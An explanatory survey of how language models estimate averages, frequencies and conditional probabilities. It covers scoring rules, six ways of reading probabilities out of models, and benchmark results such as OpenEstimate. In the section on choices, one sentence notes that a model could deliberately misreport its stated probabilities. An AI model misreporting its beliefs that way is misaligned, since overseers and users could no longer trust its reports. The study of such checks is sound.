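# How Well Language Models Estimate Real-World Quantities and Conditional Probabilities

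## What a good estimate is and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Software picks one token according to these next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Most models learn by practising this prediction on an enormous body of writing, which Liu and McDuff (2024), in *Evaluating and enhancing probabilistic reasoning in language models*, give as one possible reason why models of that time had trouble with numbers.

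A language model generates numbers the same way it generates words. If someone asks for the average weight of American men, it writes "about 90 kilograms" because those tokens were likely. The answer would read much the same whether the training text contained that figure, a similar one, or nothing of the kind, so the reliability of such answers has to be measured.

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour or internal state into a numerical estimate. The simplest readout is direct elicitation, which means asking the model for a number and taking its stated answer as its estimate. The answer may be a point estimate, which is a single best guess, or an interval, whose lower and upper bounds should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%.

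### Averages, frequencies and single events

Some questions ask for a population quantity, which is a mean or a share across a whole population, such as the average weight of American men or the share of adults with obesity. Others ask for a conditional frequency, which is how common something is within a narrower group, such as the share of 45-year-olds with a given disease. A large enough survey can answer both kinds of question. But no survey can measure the true probability of a single event, such as rain in Chicago tomorrow, because the event either happens or doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Checking the forecaster's accuracy requires many such forecasts, to see whether it rains about 70% of the time.

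Averages bring a trap of their own. Fryar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults*, report measurements from a national US health survey that put people on a scale instead of asking them what they weigh. The 2,688 men aged 20 and over averaged 90.3 kg. Two quite different ranges go with that number:

- Nine men in ten weighed between 60.9 and 131.8 kg. This is the spread among individuals, and weighing more men would not shrink it.
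- The average itself has a standard error of 0.9 kg. Two standard errors either way give roughly 88.5 to 92.1 kg, a 95% range for the average of all American men.

For a simple random sample, the standard error equals the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) divided by the square root of the number of people (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). In Habibzadeh's example, 36 people have an average blood sugar of 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30, so about 95% of individuals fall between 46 and 166. The standard error is 30/6 = 5, so the average for the population probably lies between 96 and 116.

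Suppose a model, asked for a 95% interval for the average weight of American men, answers "61 to 132 kg". That interval describes the spread of individual men's weights, not the uncertainty about their average. It still contains the true average, so a score that checks only for that will mark it correct. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on averages from randomly filtered public data, tries to prevent this mistake by asking in the prompt for uncertainty about "the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations".

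### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A cases in which B holds as well:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

According to *NCHS Releases Updates to Obesity Estimates* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 40.3% of American adults had obesity in 2021–2023, including the 9.7% of adults who had severe obesity. The probability of severe obesity given obesity is therefore 9.7/40.3, or about 24%. The probability of obesity given severe obesity is 100%, because everyone with severe obesity has obesity. P(B|A) and P(A|B) can be very different, even when the two questions differ in English by little more than word order.

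The law of total probability rebuilds an overall probability from its conditional parts:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose 2% of a population has a disease. This is the base rate, the probability that a person has the disease before we know anything else about them. A test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. The share of the population that tests positive is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%.

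Bayes' rule reverses a conditional probability:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

Out of 1,000 people, 18 with the disease test positive, and so do 49 without it. The chance that a person who tests positive has the disease is therefore 18/67, or about 27%. An estimator that answers "90%" gives P(positive|disease) instead and ignores the base rate.

The same rule works for a quantity instead of a yes/no fact. A prior is a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs about the quantity before they see new data. To get the posterior, or updated belief, we multiply the prior probability of each candidate value by the probability of the data if that value were true, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. For example, if a group's average weight is initially equally likely to be 85 kg or 90 kg, and a small sample is three times as probable if the average is 90 kg, then the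 posterior probability of 90 kg is 75%.

### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

Accuracy is how close estimates are to the true values. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen, and about 95% of their 95% intervals contain the true value. Coherence is how well a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability, whether or not the numbers are right. An estimator can easily have one of these properties and lack another, though people often confuse them.

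A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a table of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten, but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that forecasts that merely repeat the long-run average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

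A model can just as easily be accurate without being calibrated. If its estimates of average weight are typically off by half a kilogram, which is very good, but its 95% intervals extend only 100 grams to either side, most of those intervals will miss the true value.

A model that puts the share of American adults with obesity at 41% and the share without it at 60% is within a percentage point on both, but its estimates are incoherent because the two shares must sum to 100%. Answers of 10% and 90% would be coherent but wrong by 30 points. Coherence is an attractive test because it needs no answer key. Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself even on questions to which nobody knows the answer, though passing the check does not show that its estimates are accurate.

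### Scoring one set of answers

Here is an invented set of answers about the average weight of adults in five groups. For each group the model gives a point estimate, a 90% interval and a probability that the average exceeds 80 kg.

| Group | True average (kg) | Point estimate (kg) | 90% interval (kg) | Stated chance of more than 80 kg | More than 80 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 82 | 78–86 | 0.8 | yes |
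| B | 76 | 79 | 77–81 | 0.2 | no |
| C | 91 | 88 | 86–90 | 1.0 | yes |
| D | 78 | 83 | 79–87 | 0.9 | no |
| E | 70 | 71 | 68–74 | 0.0 | no |

Mean absolute error (MAE) scores the point estimates. It is the average distance from the truth, ignoring direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |estimate − truth|

The errors are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 1 kg, so the MAE is 14/5 = 2.8 kg.

Interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value:

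Coverage = (intervals containing the truth) / n

Only the intervals for A and E contain the true value, so coverage is 40% instead of the stated 90%. Five questions is a small sample, but if each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true value and the misses were independent, two or fewer hits would occur less than 1% of the time. Coverage alone is easy to game, because intervals of 0 to 300 kg would score 100%. It should be judged together with interval width, and Gneiting and Raftery propose an "interval score" that accounts for both.

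The Brier score handles probabilities of yes/no events. Code the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average the squared gaps:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

The five terms are 0.04, 0.04, 0, 0.81 and 0, so the score is 0.89/5 = 0.178, where zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. Nearly all of the penalty comes from group D, where the model assigned a 90% probability to something false. Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale his ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

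A score of 0.178 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two of the five groups are above 80 kg, and a constant answer of 40% would have scored 0.24, so the model did about a quarter better than that. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing raw scores across different sets of questions, since some sets are easier to predict. The usual remedy is a skill score, which expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. However, skill scores generally do not reward completely honest forecasts, even when the underlying score does.

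The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the gaps are not squared, exaggerating lowers the expected penalty, from 0.48 at 0.6 to 0.47 at 0.65 and 0.40 at 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's real belief is the best policy, as it is under the Brier score. Absolute error is not proper, at least for single events. It doesn't reward exaggeration in this way when the target is a measured percentage, such as the share of adults with obesity, because the estimate is compared with that percentage rather than with a yes-or-no outcome.

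Proper scores also give forecasters a practical reason to be coherent. Let one event be heavy rain tomorrow and the other be any rain. A forecast of 95% for heavy rain and 55% for any rain is incoherent, since heavy rain is rain. Predd and colleagues compare this forecast with a coherent one of 60% and 90%, adding up the squared errors for both events. The coherent forecast has the lower penalty if heavy rain comes (0.17 against 0.205), if light rain comes (0.37 against 1.105) and if the day stays dry (1.17 against 1.205). They prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, under any proper scoring rule. Many other coherent forecasts still score worse than the incoherent one. An older argument for coherence uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them.

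The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for answers that take the form of a whole distribution. Write F(y) for the probability that the answer gives to the true value being y or less, and x for the true value. Then

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

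The Brier score above tested the model at one threshold, 80 kg. CRPS applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the penalties. The result is in kilograms, like the MAE, and equals the absolute error when an answer puts all its probability on a single number. Unlike MAE or coverage, CRPS penalizes both misplaced confidence and vagueness. For group D, the point estimate alone would get a penalty of 5 kg. If we read the interval of 79 to 87 kg as a bell curve around 83, the penalty is 3.7 kg. An interval twice as wide, 75 to 91 kg, would have reduced it to 3.0 kg, because the model had reason to be less sure. But an interval of 50 to 116 kg would have raised it to 5.2 kg, which is worse than giving no interval.

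### What makes a usable test question

Every one of these scores needs a true value to compare with, but published statistics make poor test questions because a model may copy the answer instead of estimating it. The 90.3 kg figure for American men, for example, has been in a public report since June 2025. Renda and colleagues write that models train on most of recorded human knowledge, so a new question with a known answer would ordinarily require collecting new data.

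Two kinds of question avoid this problem. The first asks for statistics that nobody has had reason to write down, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. Anyone with the raw data can check the answer, which is unlikely to appear word for word in training text, but a model with good background knowledge could still reason its way close to it. The second asks about future events, whose outcomes no model can have memorised. Once an event happens, its outcome enters the text on which later models train, so people have to keep writing new forecasting questions.

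The "true" value of an obscure statistic can also be imprecise, because surveys measure fewer people in narrower groups. Fryar and colleagues' average for boys aged 16 and 17 is based on 136 boys and has a standard error of 2.7 kg. A model's estimate that differs from that average by 2 kg may be closer to the real average than the survey's figure is.

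## How a probability is read out of a language model

There are several ways to read a probability out of a language model, and they often give different numbers because they measure different things. Someone who wants to know what share of 45-year-olds have diabetes could ask the model for the percentage. They could also describe one 45-year-old and ask whether that person has diabetes, then either read the next-token probability of "yes" or ask a hundred times and count the "yes" replies. Another option is to offer the model bets.

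### Stated numbers

In direct elicitation, a researcher asks the model a question such as "What percentage of 45-year-olds have diabetes?" and software records the number in the reply. This works with any model, including those available only through a chat window, and the model can reason in writing before it answers. But the number may not match the model's other behaviour.

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models for conditional probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, such as the chance that Nicole gets sunburned given that she sunbathes. Repeated runs agreed well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.98. However, the models' ratings clustered at a few values, while human ratings spread across the scale, so a stated 85% may indicate little more than a high probability.

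A reply can also contain two different probabilities. If a model answers "12%, and I am 80% confident", the 12% is its estimate of the share and the 80% is the chance it gives that its answer is right. Much of the research on stated probabilities concerns the second kind. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on factual questions. It compared each model's stated confidence with the share of ten sampled replies that gave its most common answer. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct answers) was 0.140 with sampling and 0.068 with stated confidence. On science questions, asking for a single guess and its probability barely helped, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the error from 0.256 to 0.065. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, and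 Claude 1 did worse on science questions when it stated its confidence in a single guess.

Later studies disagreed about which kind of confidence is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that the particular answer it gave is right.

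### Next-token probabilities

The second readout uses the probabilities the model computes before it generates any token. The prompt lists the possible answers with labels such as "A" and "B" and ends with "Answer:". Software records the probability of each label as the next token, then normalises these probabilities by dividing each by their total, so that they sum to 100%.

If the labels are "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the normalised probability of "yes" is

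0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%

The remaining 96% of the probability belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of "It depends". The 25% describes only the 4% of replies that would begin with "yes" or "no". It is also sensitive to small changes. If the probability of "yes" rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the result would rise to 40%.

Many companies reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so a label's probability can be missing. Answers that take several tokens are even harder to score. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) calculates that scoring 300 airport codes by their token probabilities would take 300 to 900 runs of the model for a single distribution.

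*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), the best-known test of this readout, applied it to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. It used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, but few have given birth in the past year. A good readout would therefore give an almost even split on the question about sex and a lopsided one on the question about giving birth. Instead, each model's answers were about equally lopsided on both.

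Much of this came from the labels. Every model tended to put too much probability on whichever answer was labeled A, and this bias was especially strong in small models. To cancel out label and order effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, the averages were close to an even split on every question. A model that always answers "A" would also average to an even split. It would put 100% on one answer in any single order, but every answer would get the same probability across all orders because the model's choice doesn't depend on what the answers say.

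Answers from instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest of all the models, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

More recent models still show a mismatch, but of a different kind. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and OLMo 3.1 32B to answer the World Values Survey as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. They measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is higher when probability is divided more evenly. Entropy averaged 0.77 for human answers but between 0.17 and 0.51 for the models' next-token probabilities, because the models put far too much probability on one or two answers.

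### One person's answer and a group's share

Next-token probabilities can be so lopsided because a model may have learned to give the best answer. Suppose the model's training text makes clear that 10% of 45-year-olds have a disease, and a prompt asks whether Maria, aged 45, has it. "No" is the better answer because it is right nine times out of ten, so the model may put 99.9% on "no". Its 0.1% for "yes" would be far too low as an estimate of the share of 45-year-olds with the disease, but the same model might correctly answer "10%" if asked for that share.

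Training can push models in this direction. Tian and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies people prefer, rewards concentrating probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. A base model has a different problem, because its probability of "yes" reflects how often "yes" follows such a question in writing, and people may write about a person's health more often when something is wrong.

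Liu and colleagues also asked the three models to state, as percentages, how a group would answer. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest next-token probability.

### The probability of a sentence

Researchers can also score a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Orth and colleagues estimated P(B|A) for Nicole by giving the model the context and the supposition that she sunbathes, then computing the probability of the exact words "She will get sunburned".

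The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the probability of that text, not the probability that the text is true. "She will get sunburned" shares probability with "Her skin will burn", "She'll end up red as a lobster" and every other way of saying the same thing, so each wording gets only a small share, even if the outcome is certain. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a probability of about 0.1%, even if it is true. Some true sentences are improbable because they are so obvious that people rarely write them down.

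In Orth and colleagues' test, sentence probabilities correlated at only 0.07 to 0.19 with the same models' stated probabilities. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is per token and so corrects for length, did somewhat better, but its strongest rank correlation was only 0.38 in absolute value.

### Sampling and counting

The third way to read out a probability is to ask the model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count the replies. If 30 of 100 valid replies are "yes", the estimate is 30%. This method doesn't require access to next-token probabilities, and each conversation can include written reasoning.

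Estimating a probability by counting replies introduces sampling error. If the model's true rate of answering "yes" is p, the standard error after n independent replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 50% and n = 100, that is √(0.25/100) = 5 percentage points, and a 95% range extends about two standard errors, or 10 points, either way. Narrowing this to one point either way would take almost 10,000 replies. Even with 100 replies, an answer with a 1% chance fails to appear more than a third of the time. Refusals and other unusable replies widen the range by reducing the sample. If only 40 of the 100 replies are valid, the range is about 15 points either way.

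Sampling more replies gives a better estimate of how often the model says "yes", but that may differ from how often "yes" is true. The model's rate of "yes" replies also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At 0.2, it raises them to the fifth power and rescales them, which turns a 60/40 split into about 88/12. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked for a single flight destination in 300 separate calls at a temperature of 0.2, and every reply was Chicago's O'Hare airport.

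The same caution applies to repeated numerical estimates. If a model estimates the average weight of American men at 90 kg in all 100 runs, its answer is stable but may still be wrong.

### Stated distributions

The fourth readout is a whole distribution, because a single number doesn't show uncertainty. The model can be prompted for quantiles, such as the values that the true average has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, or for the parameters of a standard curve. For a share, a convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b).

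Suppose a model gives a = 12 and b = 88 for the share of 45-year-olds with diabetes. The mean is 12%, and the curve puts about 95% of its probability between 6% and 19%. If the model gives 120 and 880, the mean is still 12%, but the 95% range narrows to about 10% to 14%. The second answer expresses far more certainty, but a model can easily give it without having better information. Quantiles are easier to interpret, but they can contradict one another, or describe the spread of individuals when the question was about an average.

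*AutoElicit* (2024) uses language models to supply priors for statistical models. It also tests whether a language model, when given data in its prompt, combines them with the same prior that it stated, by working backwards from the model's predictions to the prior they imply.

When the possible answers form a list, the model can state a percentage for each. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models estimated the distribution of a group's answers more accurately this way than by writing out 30 simulated answers. Next-token probabilities were less accurate than assuming an even split. Liu and colleagues likewise found that stated percentages matched human answers better than next-token probabilities did, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Stated percentages better matched the shape of the distribution, but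 both methods were about equally good at identifying the most common answer.

However, stated percentages can be too even. When OLMo was not told to answer as any particular group, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match to its percentages among the 66 countries and regions, although OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are almost evenly split, so any near-even guess will match them well. Asking for percentages that sum to 100% does not always help with factual questions either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which this improved Brier scores on several datasets but worsened them for a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics.

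### Probabilities inferred from choices

The fifth readout infers a model's probability from its choices, much as economists often infer people's beliefs from theirs. Suppose a prompt says that missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm. Ordering treatment then makes sense when 2p > 1 − p, where p is the probability of disease, so a model that orders it is acting as if p were above one third. Repeating the question with different ratios narrows the range. This method assumes that the model weighs the two errors exactly as instructed. If the model avoids risk or ignores the stated ratio, the inferred probability will be wrong.

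Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to compare the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes, without assuming how bad each outcome would be. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. Each model stated the probability of the condition for 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. In a separate conversation, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

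If a model's stated probability contains everything it has inferred about the patient, then also knowing the model's choice should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The choice did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task. It reduced prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, though the averages for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were too uncertain to rule out zero. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16.3%, and smallest for fever, at 2.1%.

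A second test checked whether choices shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in another 6 the evidence was compatible with a weaker version of the pattern. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the pattern. The stated probabilities therefore summarized what drove the choices imperfectly, though fairly well for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues warn that even a model that passes both tests could be deliberately misreporting its probabilities.

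A follow-up paper, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), found closer agreement. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs per case, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets, for 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single hidden number per case. For highly capable models, a number inferred from stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and the reverse also held. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of the hidden number, which supports asking a strong model directly, although a model can be consistent across all 16 outputs and still be wrong about the case.

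Reasoning can also change the result. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a measure of disagreement between the models' decoded beliefs and their actions fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it.

### Chaining answers until they settle

The sixth readout aims at the model's prior for a quantity. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it from experiments on people. Their example concerns how long men live:

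1. The prompt describes a random 20-year-old man and asks what age he will reach. The model answers 65.
2. A computer draws a random age between 1 and 65 and gets 51.
3. The prompt now describes a 51-year-old, and the model answers 78. The computer draws an age between 1 and 78, and so on.

Here h is the lifespan and d is the current age. If each answer is a random draw from the posterior p(h|d), and the computer draws each new age from p(d|h), then the procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. After enough steps, the answers follow the prior p(h), whatever the starting age.

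Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 steps each on a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024. Lifespans settled after 2 steps and film earnings after 11. The most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. The method also produced answers to questions that models tended to avoid, such as when superhuman AI would arrive (the median was 2042). To check whether GPT-4 used the priors, Zhu and Griffiths tried to predict its separate judgments about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.86 using the chained prior and 0.85 using a flat one. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. These differences are only modest evidence that the chains had found the right prior.

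The method depends on each answer being a random draw from the posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that when it isn't, the procedure alone can produce what looks like a prior. Zhu and Griffiths had asked GPT-4 to predict 100 coin tosses after seeing 10, and their chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as if its prior favored completely biased coins. But a model that merely repeats the observed share would also end at these extremes. If it sees 7 heads in 10, it predicts 70 in 100, and the computer then tosses a simulated coin with a 70% chance of heads to generate the next 10 tosses. The number of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. On average the number does not change from step to step, so 70% of chains that start at 7 heads end at 10 and 30% end at 0.

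To address this, Cui and Yu start chains from different values and check whether they end in the same place. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini failed this check in just the way the calculation predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around 50% heads from any starting value. On lifespans, all six models they tested gave similar distributions wherever the chains began.

### Matching the readout to the question

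For a population quantity such as an average weight, the natural choice is to ask the model for a point estimate and quantiles for the average itself. Next-token probabilities are awkward to use because a number can span several tokens, and sampling shows only how much the replies vary. Chained answers make sense if the chains pass Cui and Yu's check and someone wants the model's starting assumptions, for instance to combine them with new survey data.

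Estimating a conditional frequency requires a question about the group, such as "Out of 1,000 people aged 45, how many have diabetes?" The next-token probability of "yes" in answer to a question about one member of the group may still help to rank people or groups by risk, but it should not be treated as a percentage until someone has compared it with known rates. Researchers have tested both approaches on US population data.

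For a single event, the probability a model assigns to "yes" is at least an estimate of the right quantity, since there is only one case. Asking the model to state a probability is usually more practical, especially if it reasons before answering. Running the model several times can add information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence with just two samples helped more than having a second pass judge the model's reasoning. If a decision depends on the probability, asking for the decision separately is also useful, because a model that puts the risk of disease at 5% and still orders treatment may be using information that its stated number leaves out. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can also try to read an estimate from them.

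## Estimates of averages in real populations

Someone who needs the average weight of a group of patients could weigh a few of them or ask a language model. Renda and colleagues compared these two options with OpenEstimate, a benchmark of 178 questions about averages and proportions in real data, which they released in October 2025. It measures how many real data points a model's answer is worth. When they presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they put the figure at about five for the models they tested.

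### How OpenEstimate builds its questions

The questions draw on three datasets. NHANES, the national health survey behind the weight figures for American men, supplies 74 questions from its 2017–2018 round. PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies and their funding, supplies 61, and job postings from the website Glassdoor supply 43. A program builds each question in five steps:

1. It takes a quantity, such as body weight.
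2. It draws up to three conditions at random from the other columns of the data, such as a diabetes diagnosis or a cholesterol range.
3. It keeps only the people, companies or jobs that meet all the conditions, and starts again if too few are left.
4. It computes their average and its standard error.
5. It keeps the question only if the conditions matter. Each added condition must change the average by at least 5%, and the result must differ from the overall average by more than its standard error.

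Nineteen questions have no conditions, 53 have one, 60 have two and 46 have three. A question with three conditions might ask about the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

The model answers with a prior. For an average, it gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and for a share, it gives the two parameters of a beta distribution. Under the standard prompt, the model is told to propose at least three candidate priors and work out the 68% and 95% ranges each implies before picking one. An alternative prompt also allows a log-normal distribution, which suits amounts that cannot be negative and are sometimes very large, such as company revenue. The model gets no data and cannot search the web.

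### Five data points as a yardstick

Errors in kilograms and errors in dollars are hard to compare, so Renda and colleagues divide each model's average error by the error of a small sample. For each question, they draw five members of the group at random, combine their values with a nearly flat prior (one that expresses almost no opinion), and measure how far the resulting estimate is from the average of the whole group. The small-sample error is the expected error over many such draws. A ratio below one means that the model did better than an estimate from five data points.

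This standard is fairly easy to meet. If weights within a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the mean weight of five people has a standard error of 20/√5 = 8.9 kg and misses the true mean by about 7 kg on average. A model only has to come within about 7 kg to do better than a sample of five people, and within about 3 kg to do better than a sample of 30.

The average of a small sample is also easier to beat for some subjects than for others. A few companies raise enormous sums, and a random sample of five will usually include none of them, so even a poor estimate of average funding can be closer than the sample average. A model may therefore look better on funding than on salaries even if its funding estimates are no more accurate.

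### How the models did

The most complete results are for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often its prior was closer to the truth than a sample of a given size, and how often combining the prior with the sample came closer than combining the sample with a nearly flat prior.

| Data points | Salaries: prior alone | Salaries: prior and data | Funding: prior alone | Funding: prior and data | Health: prior alone | Health: prior and data |
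|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.1% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 45.2% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 45.7% | 38.3% | 56.7% | 35.6% | 50.7% |

On its own, the prior was usually more accurate than five data points on funding and health, but less accurate on salaries. Adding the prior to five data points improved the estimate in more than 70% of cases in every domain. Each domain had only 43 to 74 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

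Most models had average errors no smaller than those of estimates based on five data points, and some did significantly worse. A model can be closer than the sample on most questions and still have a larger average error, for example if it is slightly closer on seven out of ten questions and far off on the other three.

Renda and colleagues also tested GPT-4, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They excluded the smaller Llama because its mistakes with units made its errors orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Among the remaining five, reasoning models tended to do best, but most differences were not statistically significant and no model family led in every domain.

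### Combining a prior with five weights

On salaries, o4-mini's prior usually lost to five job postings, yet adding it to those five postings usually improved the estimate. Bayes' rule explains how both can be true. If the prior is a normal curve and weights within the group are roughly normal too, the updated estimate is a weighted average:

posterior mean = (k × prior mean + n × sample mean) / (k + n), with k = σ²/τ²

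Here n is the number of people weighed, σ is the standard deviation of individual weights, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. The prior has the same effect as adding k people to the sample who all weigh what the model guessed.

Suppose a group's true average is 80 kg and σ is 20 kg. A model gives a prior with a mean of 92 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg, so k = 400/100 = 4. Five people from the group weigh 52, 61, 70, 83 and 104 kg, an average of 74 kg. Then

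posterior mean = (4 × 92 + 5 × 74) / (4 + 5) = 738/9 = 82 kg

The combined estimate is off by 2 kg, although the model was off by 12 kg and the sample by 6 kg.

Some of this is luck, because the model guessed too high and the sample happened to come out too low. If the five people had averaged 86 kg, the combined estimate would have been 88.7 kg, which is worse than the sample alone. But over all possible samples of five, the combined estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 7.3 kg, against 8.9 kg for the sample alone. The prior makes the estimates about 5 kg too high on average, but it also makes them vary much less from one sample to the next.

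Now suppose the model makes the same guess of 92 kg but gives a standard deviation of 2 kg. Then k = 100, and the five real people hardly count:

posterior mean = (100 × 92 + 5 × 74) / 105 = 91.1 kg

The 95% range runs from about 87 to 95 kg and excludes the true value. The typical error is now 11.4 kg, so it would have been better not to ask the model. Weighing more people reduces the error slowly. With 20 people, the typical error is still 10 kg, compared with 4.5 kg without the prior.

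Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the general condition. They state it for regression coefficients, which say how much a prediction, such as a house price, changes with one feature when the others stay the same. For a simple average, if the prior's mean is wrong by δ, the prior beats a flat one on average when

n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

A prior therefore helps at any sample size if its error is at most about 1.4 times its standard deviation. In the example, when τ is 10 kg, the limit is 14 kg, so a prior with an error of 12 kg helps at any sample size. When τ is 2 kg, a prior with the same error helps only if the sample has one or two people.

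Because a model's stated standard deviation is often wrong, Zou and Liu also tried ignoring it and choosing the τ that makes the observed data most probable. In the example, τ² would be (92 − 74)² − 400/5 = 244. The prior would then count as only 1.6 people, and the combined estimate would be 78.4 kg. A single comparison is little evidence for τ, but Zou and Liu set it from four to ten coefficients at once. In a test with random coefficients, which no model could have guessed, Claude Opus 4.7's prior did worse than a standard prior centered on zero, and choosing τ from the data cut that gap to about a quarter of its size. On three benchmarks where the model's guesses were good, using its stated standard deviations instead gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower.

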